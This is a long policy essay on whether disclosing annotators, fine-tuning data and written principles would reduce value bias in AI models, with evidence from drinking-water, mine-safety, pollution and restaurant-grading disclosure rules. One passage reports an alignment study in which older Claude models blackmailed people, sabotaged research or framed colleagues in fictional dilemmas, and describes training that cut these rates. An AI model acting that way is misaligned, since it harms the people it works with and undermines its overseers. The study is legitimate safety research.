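The people who rate answers determine a model's values less than one might expect, at least for individuals. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had judged whether texts were, for example, offensive, polite or safe. They trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, then from the text plus either the person's age, gender, race and education or just an identification number.

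For people the model had already seen, the demographic facts improved its predictions a little, and the identification number improved them much more. Adding the demographics to the number made no substantial difference. The small gain from demographics came mainly from people whose rare combination of traits effectively identified them. For people the model had not seen, adding demographics to the text barely improved its predictions.

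Other studies support this. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that an apparent effect of gender on how people labelled tweets disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual annotators and between tweets. *Who and What?* (2026) searched an international dataset for effects that held up in both halves of a randomly divided pool of annotators. Only one trait had such an effect by itself, and it was a moral attitude, the weight people give to care, rather than a demographic category. About 40% of the effects that held up combined a trait with some feature of the text. One pattern involving Egyptian annotators and abusive words appeared in only one half, so a different sample of Egyptians might have taught a model something different.

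However, the four traits Orlikowski and colleagues studied did not include country, religion or politics, which are the most relevant to value bias. They also cite earlier work in which background mattered most when the text concerned the annotator's own group, as when gay people rated homophobic posts. The makeup of an annotator pool might therefore affect how a model discusses Islam even if it hardly affects how the model summarises emails.

 

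The other qualification is statistical, and it probably matters more for a disclosure rule. A trait can be nearly useless for predicting one person's choice and still shift the average that a reward model learns. Suppose 52% of one group and 48% of another prefer the job abroad. Knowing someone's group would barely help predict their choice. But with perfect training at β = 0.1, a model that starts out evenly split would recommend the job 69% of the time if trained on the first group's ratings and 31% of the time if trained on the second group's.

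So the better test is to train models on different groups' ratings and compare the models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers about 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups.

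| Choice the researchers varied | Difference it made |
|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative raters | 5.0 percentage points in emotional awareness |
| White or Black raters | 4.7 percentage points in emotional awareness |
| Female or male raters | 3.4 percentage points in toxicity |
| Keeping every rating or only the majority's | About 53% more reduction in toxicity |
| Five-point scale or a yes-or-no choice | About 22% more reduction in toxicity |

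The first three rows are in percentage points and the last two are relative changes, so they aren't directly comparable. Ali and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the technical choices had the stronger effects. Raters' identity made a modest difference, even though the prompts were about gender, on which these groups might be expected to disagree. Agreement within each group was also low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so women's ratings, for example, didn't give a model a single view to learn.

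### When a model's opinions appear

Ratings usually come after a stage called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through both stages. They took four pretrained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

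Most of the change came from the example answers, and it came early. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, became 15 points more supportive of immigration. These shifts matched the relevant examples, of which 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets' creators had wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them a view on immigration.

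Training on two popular sets of preference ratings then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the shifts minimal, which slightly understates them, since support on climate change rose by 20 to 27 points with two of the three methods they tried. But they found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in tone, length or style, which plausibly explains why most shifts were smaller. An annotator of any nationality can't express a view on immigration by choosing between two polite, neutral answers about it.

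To find out what ratings could do, the researchers built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. They marked the supportive answer as preferred in every pair and trained the Llama model with each method.

| Training method | Change in support for immigration |
|---|---|
| PPO, which uses a reward model and the penalty described above | 0 points |
| SimPO, which drops the comparison with the starting model | +15 points |
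| DPO, which trains directly on the pairs | +53 points |

The preferences were identical in all three cases. Slocum and colleagues prove that PPO and DPO have the same ideal end point, so the gap between their results shows how far from it real training can end up. When Bhatia and colleagues lowered the penalty, PPO moved the model further. Even if a developer disclosed every rating it collected, a reader who didn't know the training method and its settings couldn't predict the result.

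Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found something similar in much larger models. The researchers compared the finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only the supervised stage after pretraining. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on safety measures such as how often they refused harmless requests. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other models, and they tested safety rather than opinions about family or religion.

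A disclosure about annotators should therefore cover whoever wrote the example answers, not just whoever rated them. For InstructGPT, the same contractors did both. In WildChat, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and Bhatia and colleagues suspect that models trained on them picked up GPT-3.5's habit of neutrality. Even a count of problematic examples might reveal little. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait often does surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model.

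### Instructions, AI judges and written principles

Raters' employers tell them what counts as good work. In 2022, OpenAI wrote that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of its annotators and also of its researchers, who wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the model, since their requests supplied most of the prompts. The first people on the waiting list for access were OpenAI employees, which tilted the group of customers towards the company's networks.

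Changing the instructions could reverse a judgment even if the annotator stayed the same. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It also instructed them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged even on easy questions. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out, the instructions changed over the course of the project, so publishing one version would not fully describe them.

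Many developers now have an AI model do some of the rating. A developer with a narrow pool of human raters might try to compensate by telling the model to judge as, say, a Black woman would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this approach with 11 demographic profiles. On politeness, the profiles often brought the AI judges' ratings closer to those of the relevant group, but mainly because the judges had been rating everything too low and any profile tended to raise their ratings. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a judge's ratings, the less closely they matched the group's. If a developer used such profiles and reported "feedback from 11 demographic perspectives", it would be describing its prompts and not the views of people in those groups.

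AI judges and AI-written examples usually follow written principles, which gives the people who write those principles a lot of power. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. It names five people as authors, along with several Claude models and many other contributors, and states that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour. The document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to the summary of an interview with Askell (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws*).

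Experiments at Anthropic suggest that such a document can have a large effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. Training the models on thousands of examples of an assistant behaving properly in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

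The researchers got much better results with a smaller set of conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical problems. Claude wrote the users' questions from sections of the constitution, drafted the answers, and then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section better. A model trained on these conversations misbehaved about 1% of the time. Without the final rewriting, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

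No human annotator wrote or rated the advice in this pipeline, so a table of annotators for that dataset would be empty. The text with the most influence is publicly available.

But these experiments don't show that a reader could predict a model's views on divorce from its constitution. The tests covered blackmail and sabotage, which nearly every culture condemns. The researchers also didn't compare two constitutions with different values, so some of the improvement may have come from more careful writing rather than the particular principles. And Durmus and colleagues' model was still closest to American opinion on democracy and the economy, even though its principles encouraged it to consider other perspectives.

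OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following "relevant social and professional norms".

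For value bias, the difficulty is in the word "relevant". When a woman in Jakarta asks whether to move abroad against her parents' wishes, the relevant norms could be her parents', her friends' or those of the company she wants to join. The emphasis on human agency probably favours helping her decide for herself. That approach is defensible but not neutral, because cultures weigh individual choice and family duty differently. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it wants models to follow instructions rather than the company's own view of what is good for society, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

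Published principles also describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may not be how they do behave. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which cites Reuters. The principles change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe another revision on 18 August, ten weeks before the October one. A buyer would need to know which version OpenAI used to train the model, and how.

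### Which disclosure would say the most?

Annotators' demographics are probably the least informative of the three, although reformers ask for them most often. They predict individual ratings poorly, and the best direct test found differences of a few percentage points between models trained on different groups. They would be most useful in extreme cases. The Jakarta bank, for example, would want to know if a developer had no Indonesian speakers rating its Indonesian answers. Broad figures for each language would show this without exposing individual annotators, as more detailed tables could.

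An advantage of written principles is that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish theirs, and there is fairly strong evidence that training on them can change a model's behaviour. Their weakness is that they are general. Most developers could endorse honesty and care, but two models trained on those principles might still answer questions about divorce differently.

Rating guidelines would probably be the most informative, if they include the worked examples and rulings on hard cases that turn general principles into decisions about particular answers. A guideline to prefer balanced answers on abortion, or to treat disapproval of divorce as harmful, would give the bank a specific prediction that it could check in an afternoon. The same applies to the instructions a developer gives to an AI that writes or judges examples. OpenAI published its guidelines and its annotators' nationalities for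 InstructGPT, but its legally required summary for GPT-6 Astra contains neither.

This ranking is a judgment based on indirect evidence. None of these studies gave the same raters two sets of guidelines on contested moral questions, trained a model on each set of ratings, and compared the effect with that of changing the raters. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that the effect of different instructions needed more study. Developers could run this experiment cheaply on a small model, and the result would show whether a disclosure rule should prioritize information about the raters or about their instructions.

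## When has mandatory disclosure changed what producers do?

Even a highly informative disclosure reduces value bias only if the developer changes the model in response. In other fields, some disclosure rules have changed what producers do. US water suppliers broke health standards about a third less often once they had to publish their violations. Under other disclosure rules, mines had 13% fewer injuries and power plants cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7%. Hardly anyone disputed that fewer violations, injuries and emissions were better. AI developers would probably respond less to a rule about the makeup of their data, because there is no such agreement about the best mix of languages or annotators.

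### Drinking water

Some of the strongest evidence comes from disclosure rules for American tap water. In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to make every community water supplier produce an annual report for its customers, listing any violations of federal standards. The first reports covered 1998. Larger suppliers had to do more to distribute them.

| People served | What the supplier must do | Suppliers in the national study |
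|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | Provide the report on request | 25,847 |
| 501 to 9,999 | Publish it, for example in a local newspaper | 16,906 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | Mail it to customers | 3,732 |
| 100,000 or more | Mail it and post it online | 415 |

These size thresholds let researchers compare similar suppliers with different duties. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They found that larger suppliers, which had to mail their reports, reduced total violations by 30% to 44%. They also found that severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules.

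*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) extended the work to 46,900 suppliers nationwide. Suppliers that served 500 people or fewer did not have to publish their reports. The study paired each supplier that did have to publish with an exempt one that had the same type of ownership and water source, was in the same region, and had a similar record of health violations. It then compared how the two groups changed after the rule, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as an unusually wet year.

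Among suppliers that had to publish, the average number of health violations fell by 0.023 a year. Among the matched suppliers it rose by 0.016. The estimated effect is therefore:

−0.023 − 0.016 = −0.039 violations per supplier per year

The suppliers that had to publish averaged 0.119 violations a year, so this is a fall of about 33%, or about one fewer violation per supplier every 26 years. The effect appeared immediately and was about the same size in 2001, the last year of the study. Baker and colleagues found no effect when they tested false start dates of 1994, 1995, 1996 and 1997, which suggests that the two groups' violation rates were not already diverging before the rule.

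The researchers could no longer detect an effect when they dropped the 4,147 suppliers serving 10,000 people or more and used their preferred adjustment for size, so larger suppliers may account for much of the improvement. Suppliers can also time their sampling to avoid finding a violation, and the national data would not reveal this.

It is unclear whether the form of the report mattered. When Baker and colleagues tested each duty separately, mailing the report had no detectable effect, but posting it online did. When they tested all the duties together, they found the opposite. They conclude that having to disclose at all mattered more than the method.

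Customers probably did little. Nearly all water suppliers are local monopolies, and only about 3% of household water is for drinking, so a supplier loses almost nothing if a worried family switches to bottled water. Customers could have complained to politicians instead, but then one might expect a stronger effect in richer or better-educated places, and Baker and colleagues found no consistent pattern of this kind. They think operators most likely learned to run their systems better. The operators already knew about their violations, because they had been reporting them to the government for years, but they seem to have become more attentive to preventing new ones.

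### Mine safety and investors

Investors seem to have had more influence over mining companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires those registered with the US securities regulator, the SEC, to include mine-safety records in their financial reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) lists what they must report, including safety violations, related legal actions and deaths. They must also promptly file a separate notice after receiving certain serious safety orders.

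The government's mine-safety agency already published mines' safety records on its website, so the Dodd-Frank rule is an unusually clean test of whether it matters where information appears. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* describes a study by Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett. At mines whose owners had to follow the rule, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to other mines. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the companies spent time or money on safety and did not just improve their paperwork.

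Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* adds that the study covered 151 SEC-registered owners and counted citations per hour of inspection. The hourly rate matters because a simple count would fall if inspectors visited less often. Mine operators report safety information themselves, so some of the fall in injuries could be due to under-reporting, but that would not explain the fall in citations.

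Christensen and colleagues also studied how investors responded when a mine received an "imminent danger" order. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when the company also filed a notice with the SEC as when the order appeared only on the safety agency's website. For citations, the typical share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when there was also a filing. Investors routinely read SEC filings, and many may not have known the agency's website existed. An AI developer's training summary on a general help page is more like the agency's website than an SEC filing.

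### Pollution, trans fat and pay

The US Toxics Release Inventory is probably the most famous disclosure rule, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade. Some heavy polluters' share prices fell when the first figures came out, so managers had reasons to act, including embarrassment and pressure from investors.

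It is unclear how much pollution itself fell. Companies could estimate their releases, so a new estimation method could lower the reported figure without any change in actual releases. Researchers found that the reported falls in lead and nitric acid did not match readings from government air monitors. Other environmental laws also tightened in these years, and almost every large factory in the relevant industries had to report, which left few good comparisons for measuring the effect of disclosure.

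A newer rule on greenhouse gases is a better comparison. Since 2010, US facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions, and the government publishes the figures. Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, used difference-in-differences and found that power plants under the rule reduced their emission rates by 7%. This is much smaller than the fall in the Toxics Release Inventory's raw figures, and a more realistic guide to how much disclosure alone can reduce pollution.

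Mandatory trans fat labelling seems to have led American manufacturers to change their recipes because they expected to lose sales. Food labels have had to list trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, since 2006, and many manufacturers changed their recipes before the deadline. Between 2000 and 2009, the level of trans fat in the blood of white American adults fell by 58%. The label was not the only cause, since New York and other places restricted trans fat in restaurants during the same period. Manufacturers could also use substitute oils, which let them remove trans fat without discontinuing their products.

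When a published figure improves, it matters how it improved. Since 2018, British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the gap between their men's and women's average hourly pay. Economists compared employers just above that threshold with those just below it and found that the gap narrowed, mostly because men's pay grew more slowly rather than because women's grew faster.

Suppose men at a company earn £20 an hour on average and women earn £16, a gap of 20%. The company could reduce the gap to 18% by raising women's pay to £16.40 or by letting men's pay fall to about £19.50. The published figure would be the same, but only the first change would give women more money. Managers probably respond to disclosure because they worry about their reputation with staff and the press, and holding down raises is a cheap way to protect it.

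### The dispute over Los Angeles restaurants

For years, the standard example of successful disclosure was the letter grade in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants. In November 1997, a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county responded by requiring inspectors to give every restaurant a grade card, starting in January 1998. Most cities in the county soon made restaurants display the card.

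*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that the grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California and with other digestive illnesses. It also reported that an A grade began to bring in about 5% more revenue than a B, whereas scores had made no difference to revenue when customers couldn't see them.

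The 20% figure became very influential. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading, and that officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates the researchers identified.

Ho and colleagues had also believed the figure and used it to plan a randomised trial of grading near Seattle. When they collected more data, they found that Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history just before Los Angeles introduced grades. The main source seems to have been a single egg ranch. Illness then fell across the region as egg producers introduced testing and vaccination. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and in neighbouring Orange County, which did not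 grade its restaurants.

| | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and about 41% in Orange County. Northern California had been largely unaffected by the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of grading.

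Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test by applying the original model to the other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading policy. The estimated reduction in hospital admissions from mandatory grading was about 27% in Los Angeles and about 24% in these counties. They also found that the original model left out a term it needed. When they added it and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

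Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They confirmed that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and Northern California, but found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They argued that this could be because the benefits of grading spread to neighbouring counties.

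*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) gives several reasons to doubt this. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, so few people in its outer counties regularly eat in Los Angeles. Illness had been falling since 1994. The supposed effect also appeared across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most of the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants. Adding two earlier years of data removed the evidence of an effect. Jin and Leslie did accept that results with the missing term were more trustworthy.

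Ho and colleagues make the stronger case. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, but their result makes the rise in scores harder to interpret. Jin and Leslie recognised that scores might rise because inspectors became more lenient, and they used the fall in illness to show that kitchens had become cleaner. Without that evidence, leniency is again a possible explanation. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, analysed more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws in how grading worked in practice. In New York, for instance, scores varied so much between inspectors that the grades were unreliable.

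Some evidence from other cities is favourable. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that compared the city with the rest of New York State. That comparison could be wrong in the same way, since something else could have changed in the city. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp in San Francisco, found that restaurants were less likely to get a second warning for poor hygiene if Yelp had displayed the first. So grades and warnings may well improve some kitchens, but the claim that they sharply reduced illness in Los Angeles no longer has good support.

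### When disclosure becomes routine

According to Fung and colleagues, disclosure becomes part of everyday decisions through a cycle. People see a piece of information while making a routine decision, such as where to eat, and some of them choose differently. Producers notice that their customers are behaving differently and adjust their product. Fung and colleagues used restaurant grades as their model case because diners see the grade at the door and understand it at a glance.

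Two of the cases here complicate this account. Ho and colleagues point out that Fung and colleagues based the restaurant example entirely on the Los Angeles evidence, part of which no longer holds up. Fung and colleagues also expected the effect of the water reports to fade, because suppliers gained little from disclosing and no citizen groups were using the reports to press for better water. Baker and colleagues found that it had not faded after four years. If operators were responding to their own figures, the reports worked without the public having to act on them.

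The mining case fits the theory better. The safety records had been public before, but they affected investors' decisions much more once they appeared in documents investors already read. Managers then had to consider how investors would react to the records, as well as prepare for inspections.

The clearer successes have four things in common. Each rule produced a number that people could compare across producers or over time, and people agreed which direction was better. Producers could change the outcome by their own efforts. Either someone with power over the producer was watching, or the producer's own staff took the number seriously. The table applies these conditions to each case and to the makeup of training data.

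| What producers disclose | Comparable number | Agreed direction | Producer's control | Who might make the producer act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water violations | Breaches of federal limits | Fewer | High | Probably its own operators |
| Mine-safety records | Citations and deaths | Fewer | High, at some cost in output | Investors |
| Power-plant emissions | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Lower | Fairly high | Unclear |
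| Trans fat | Grams per serving | Lower | High, with substitute oils | Customers it expects to lose |
| Gender pay gap | Percentage gap | Closer to zero | High | Staff and the press |
| Restaurant hygiene | Letter grade | Higher | Fairly high | Diners |
| Makeup of training data | None yet | None, except at the extremes | High over the data, lower over the model's values | Perhaps business customers |

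These conditions come from a few cases, most chosen because researchers had found an effect. They may not be necessary, and meeting them does not guarantee success. Heart-surgery report cards, for example, used a comparable number, and people agreed on which direction was better, but research cited by Ho and colleagues found that the report cards did more harm than good.

### Scoring AI companies on transparency

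The closest evidence from AI comes from a voluntary scheme, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford. It scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about their data, models and users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of all three editions.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
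|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Researchers collected it for six companies; the rest submitted reports |

The rise in 2024 was to some extent a success for public scoring. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal processes for preparing their reports. But the scoring method had also changed. In 2023 companies got credit only for facts they had already published, whereas in 2024 they could also disclose new facts in their reports to the researchers. Some of the new information was also less impressive than it sounds. The use of human labour to create training data was one of the areas with the most new disclosure, but several companies simply clarified that they used none.

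The average then fell by 17 points in 2025. Part of this fall is also an artefact, because the researchers rewrote the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they made several of them harder to meet. They also scored some secretive companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. But new entrants can't account for the whole fall. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose own scores fell, by an average of 15.5 points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6.

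Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but withheld all three in 2025. It was still one of the three highest scorers. Wan and colleagues do not separate the effect of such reversals from that of the tougher indicators, so it is unclear how much of the 17-point fall came from companies disclosing less.

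The index can't show what scoring caused, because it has no comparison group of similar, unscored companies. It is still a useful test of the four conditions because it meets three of them. It gives each company a single number, everyone involved agrees that a higher score means more transparency, and a company can raise its score just by publishing. It lacks the fourth, an audience with power, because no law requires a minimum score and a low score does not seem to drive away many customers.

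The pattern of scores fits this explanation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid ranking embarrassingly low but have little reason to be highly transparent. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Perhaps business customers ask more questions before they buy, which would be encouraging for the Jakarta bank. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and three companies are too few to tell which explanation is right.

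IBM's score of 95 shows that a developer can disclose far more than most do, but its rivals did not follow its example. Developers published the EU summaries in large numbers once the AI Office could impose fines. Scoring can encourage companies that are already willing to disclose, but the others seem to need an enforced legal duty.

The index covers some of the facts a composition disclosure would include. It has one indicator for the mix of languages in the training text, another for the mix of subject areas, and a third for data workers' location, pay and protections. Each is worth one point in 100, so a company could omit all three and still score 97. A developer earns the language point even if it discloses that its corpus is 99% English, and earns nothing more for reducing that share. A company could therefore get a perfect score without changing its model. Gender Shades, by contrast,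 was an audit that published the error rates of face-analysis systems.

### Does data makeup meet the conditions?

A regulator could probably create a comparable number once it had settled how developers should count their text. Choosing how to combine dozens of language shares into one figure would be harder. Suppose one corpus is 60% English and 40% Chinese, and another is 70% English with 3% in each of ten other languages. The first has more non-English text, but the second has eleven languages with a share of at least 1%, compared with two in the first. If Indonesian is one of the ten, the Jakarta bank would prefer the second corpus, even though it has a larger share of English.

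Agreeing on which way the mix of training data should change would be harder still. If the aim were to match the world's population, about 0.1% of the text should be Bulgarian. If it were to include only the EU's 24 official languages, in equal shares, the figure would be about 4.2%. A developer that raised its Bulgarian share from 0.5% to 1% would move away from the first target and towards the second. Water suppliers never had this problem, since their customers all wanted fewer bacteria in the water.

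People would agree more about extreme cases. Few would defend a company that sold a chatbot in Indonesia but had no Indonesian speakers rating its answers. Disclosure might push companies to correct glaring gaps like this even if it did nothing to improve an ordinary mix. The response to trans fat labels suggests that a producer might fix such a gap before having to disclose it, if it expected customers to care and the fix was cheap.

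Developers control their data about as fully as water suppliers control their treatment. They choose which text to use, how often to repeat it and whom to pay for ratings. But a water report describes the outcome that matters, so a supplier that reduces its violations has by definition made its water safer. A table of languages describes only an input, and a developer that adds Indonesian text may still produce a model whose answers are no closer to Indonesian opinion, as the Indian models suggest.

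A developer could also improve its figure the way British employers narrowed their pay gaps. If a corpus has 980 billion tokens of English and 20 billion of Bulgarian, cutting the English to 480 billion doubles the Bulgarian share from 2% to 4%. The model would learn from the same Bulgarian text as before and would probably be worse at English.

Investors are unlikely to respond to training data disclosures as they did to disclosures in mining. A dangerous mine can close, which costs its owner money, but a chatbot that sounds American to Indonesians has a much less obvious effect on profits. Large business customers and government buyers could have more influence if they required chatbots to reflect local values as a condition of purchase.

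That leaves the developer's own staff, who could respond without outside pressure, as water operators seem to have done. They would have more to learn than the operators, who already knew about their violations. But the operators had legal limits for judging whether their water was safe. An engineer who discovers that 0.3% of a corpus is Indonesian has nothing to compare it with, and could reasonably decide that it is enough.

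## Do users and buyers act on what is disclosed?

An engineer with no standard for how much Indonesian training text is enough may still add more if customers complain or leave. To prompt that, customers would have to read the disclosure, understand it and have another product to switch to. Most consumers don't read it. Professional buyers are more likely to act on disclosures, but the US government, which sets conditions on political bias in its AI contracts, asks mostly about how a model behaves and very little about whose text it was trained on.

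### The case against disclosure

The best-known case against disclosure rules is *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), in which the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that such rules fail so regularly that lawmakers should stop relying on them. An accurate disclosure about a mortgage or an operation has to be long, and people skip long documents or lose track of what they say (the overload problem). Many adults also lack the reading or number skills to use even a fairly clear document. Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't expect psychology to help, because people distort information in so many ways that a disclosure designed to correct one bias can trigger another.

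Shorter documents would not solve what they call the accumulation problem, which is that readers must divide their attention among all the disclosures they receive. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of the book, cites a passage in which they imagine someone who reads every disclosure for a day, starting with the fine print in a television commercial and the warnings on the toaster. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor estimated that an American internet user would need more than 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited.

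People often don't read what is disclosed to them. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) describes a study by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen of browsing records from more than 90,000 American households. Only one or two in a thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement.

In theory, a few careful readers can protect everyone else, because a company that can't tell them from other customers has to treat everyone well to keep them. But there have to be enough careful readers to affect sales. Suppose a chatbot has a million Indonesian subscribers, and they open its training summary as often as shoppers opened those licences. Then 1,000 to 2,000 of them would open it. If a tenth of those cancelled, which seems high, the company would lose at most 200 subscribers, or 0.02%. No study seems to have counted how many people open the EU summaries, but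 people are unlikely to open a document on a general help page more often than one on the way to the checkout.

In The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that intermediaries don't justify disclosure rules either, because good intermediaries can work without such rules and are a substitute for them. For AI, this is partly right. Researchers discovered the Western tilt of chatbots by asking them survey questions, which requires no disclosure law. But nobody outside OpenAI can find out how much of GPT-6 Astra's training text is Indonesian unless OpenAI reports it.

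Other scholars think they go too far. According to a review of the book in The Regulatory Review, they ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Bubb accuses them of replacing an excessive faith in disclosure with an equally sweeping presumption against it. He would rather test which disclosures work.

### Calories, privacy notices and payday loans

Tests of disclosure have had mixed results so far. Calorie labels are about as simple as a disclosure can be, and they appear at the moment people choose. In January 2025, Cochrane, a network that pools the results of health studies, published a review of 25 studies, which found that labels reduced the calories people selected by an average of 1.8%, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. Polden and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 6,500 customers before and after England began requiring large restaurant chains and similar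 businesses to print calories on menus, and found no significant change in the calories people bought.

Simplifying disclosures has also had mixed results. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested privacy notices written with the techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend, as well as warning boxes that listed only the practices people would least expect. None of the simplified versions left people better informed or changed their behaviour. In experiments by the Behavioural Insights Team, however, rewriting contract terms as questions and answers improved people's understanding of them by about a third. That supports the view that wording matters, but people can understand a term and still accept it.

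The best evidence for the other side comes from payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that people are supposed to repay from their next paycheck but often renew. *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2017) describes an experiment at the stores of a national payday lending chain. The researchers put short messages on the envelopes that held borrowers' cash and later compared how much people borrowed. The figures are from J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*.

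| What the envelope showed | Fall in borrowing per pay cycle | Fall relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| The loan's fees in dollars, adding up over time | $55 | 23% |
| The loan's annual interest rate beside those of other kinds of credit | $38 | 16% |
| How long borrowers typically take to repay | $28 | 12% |

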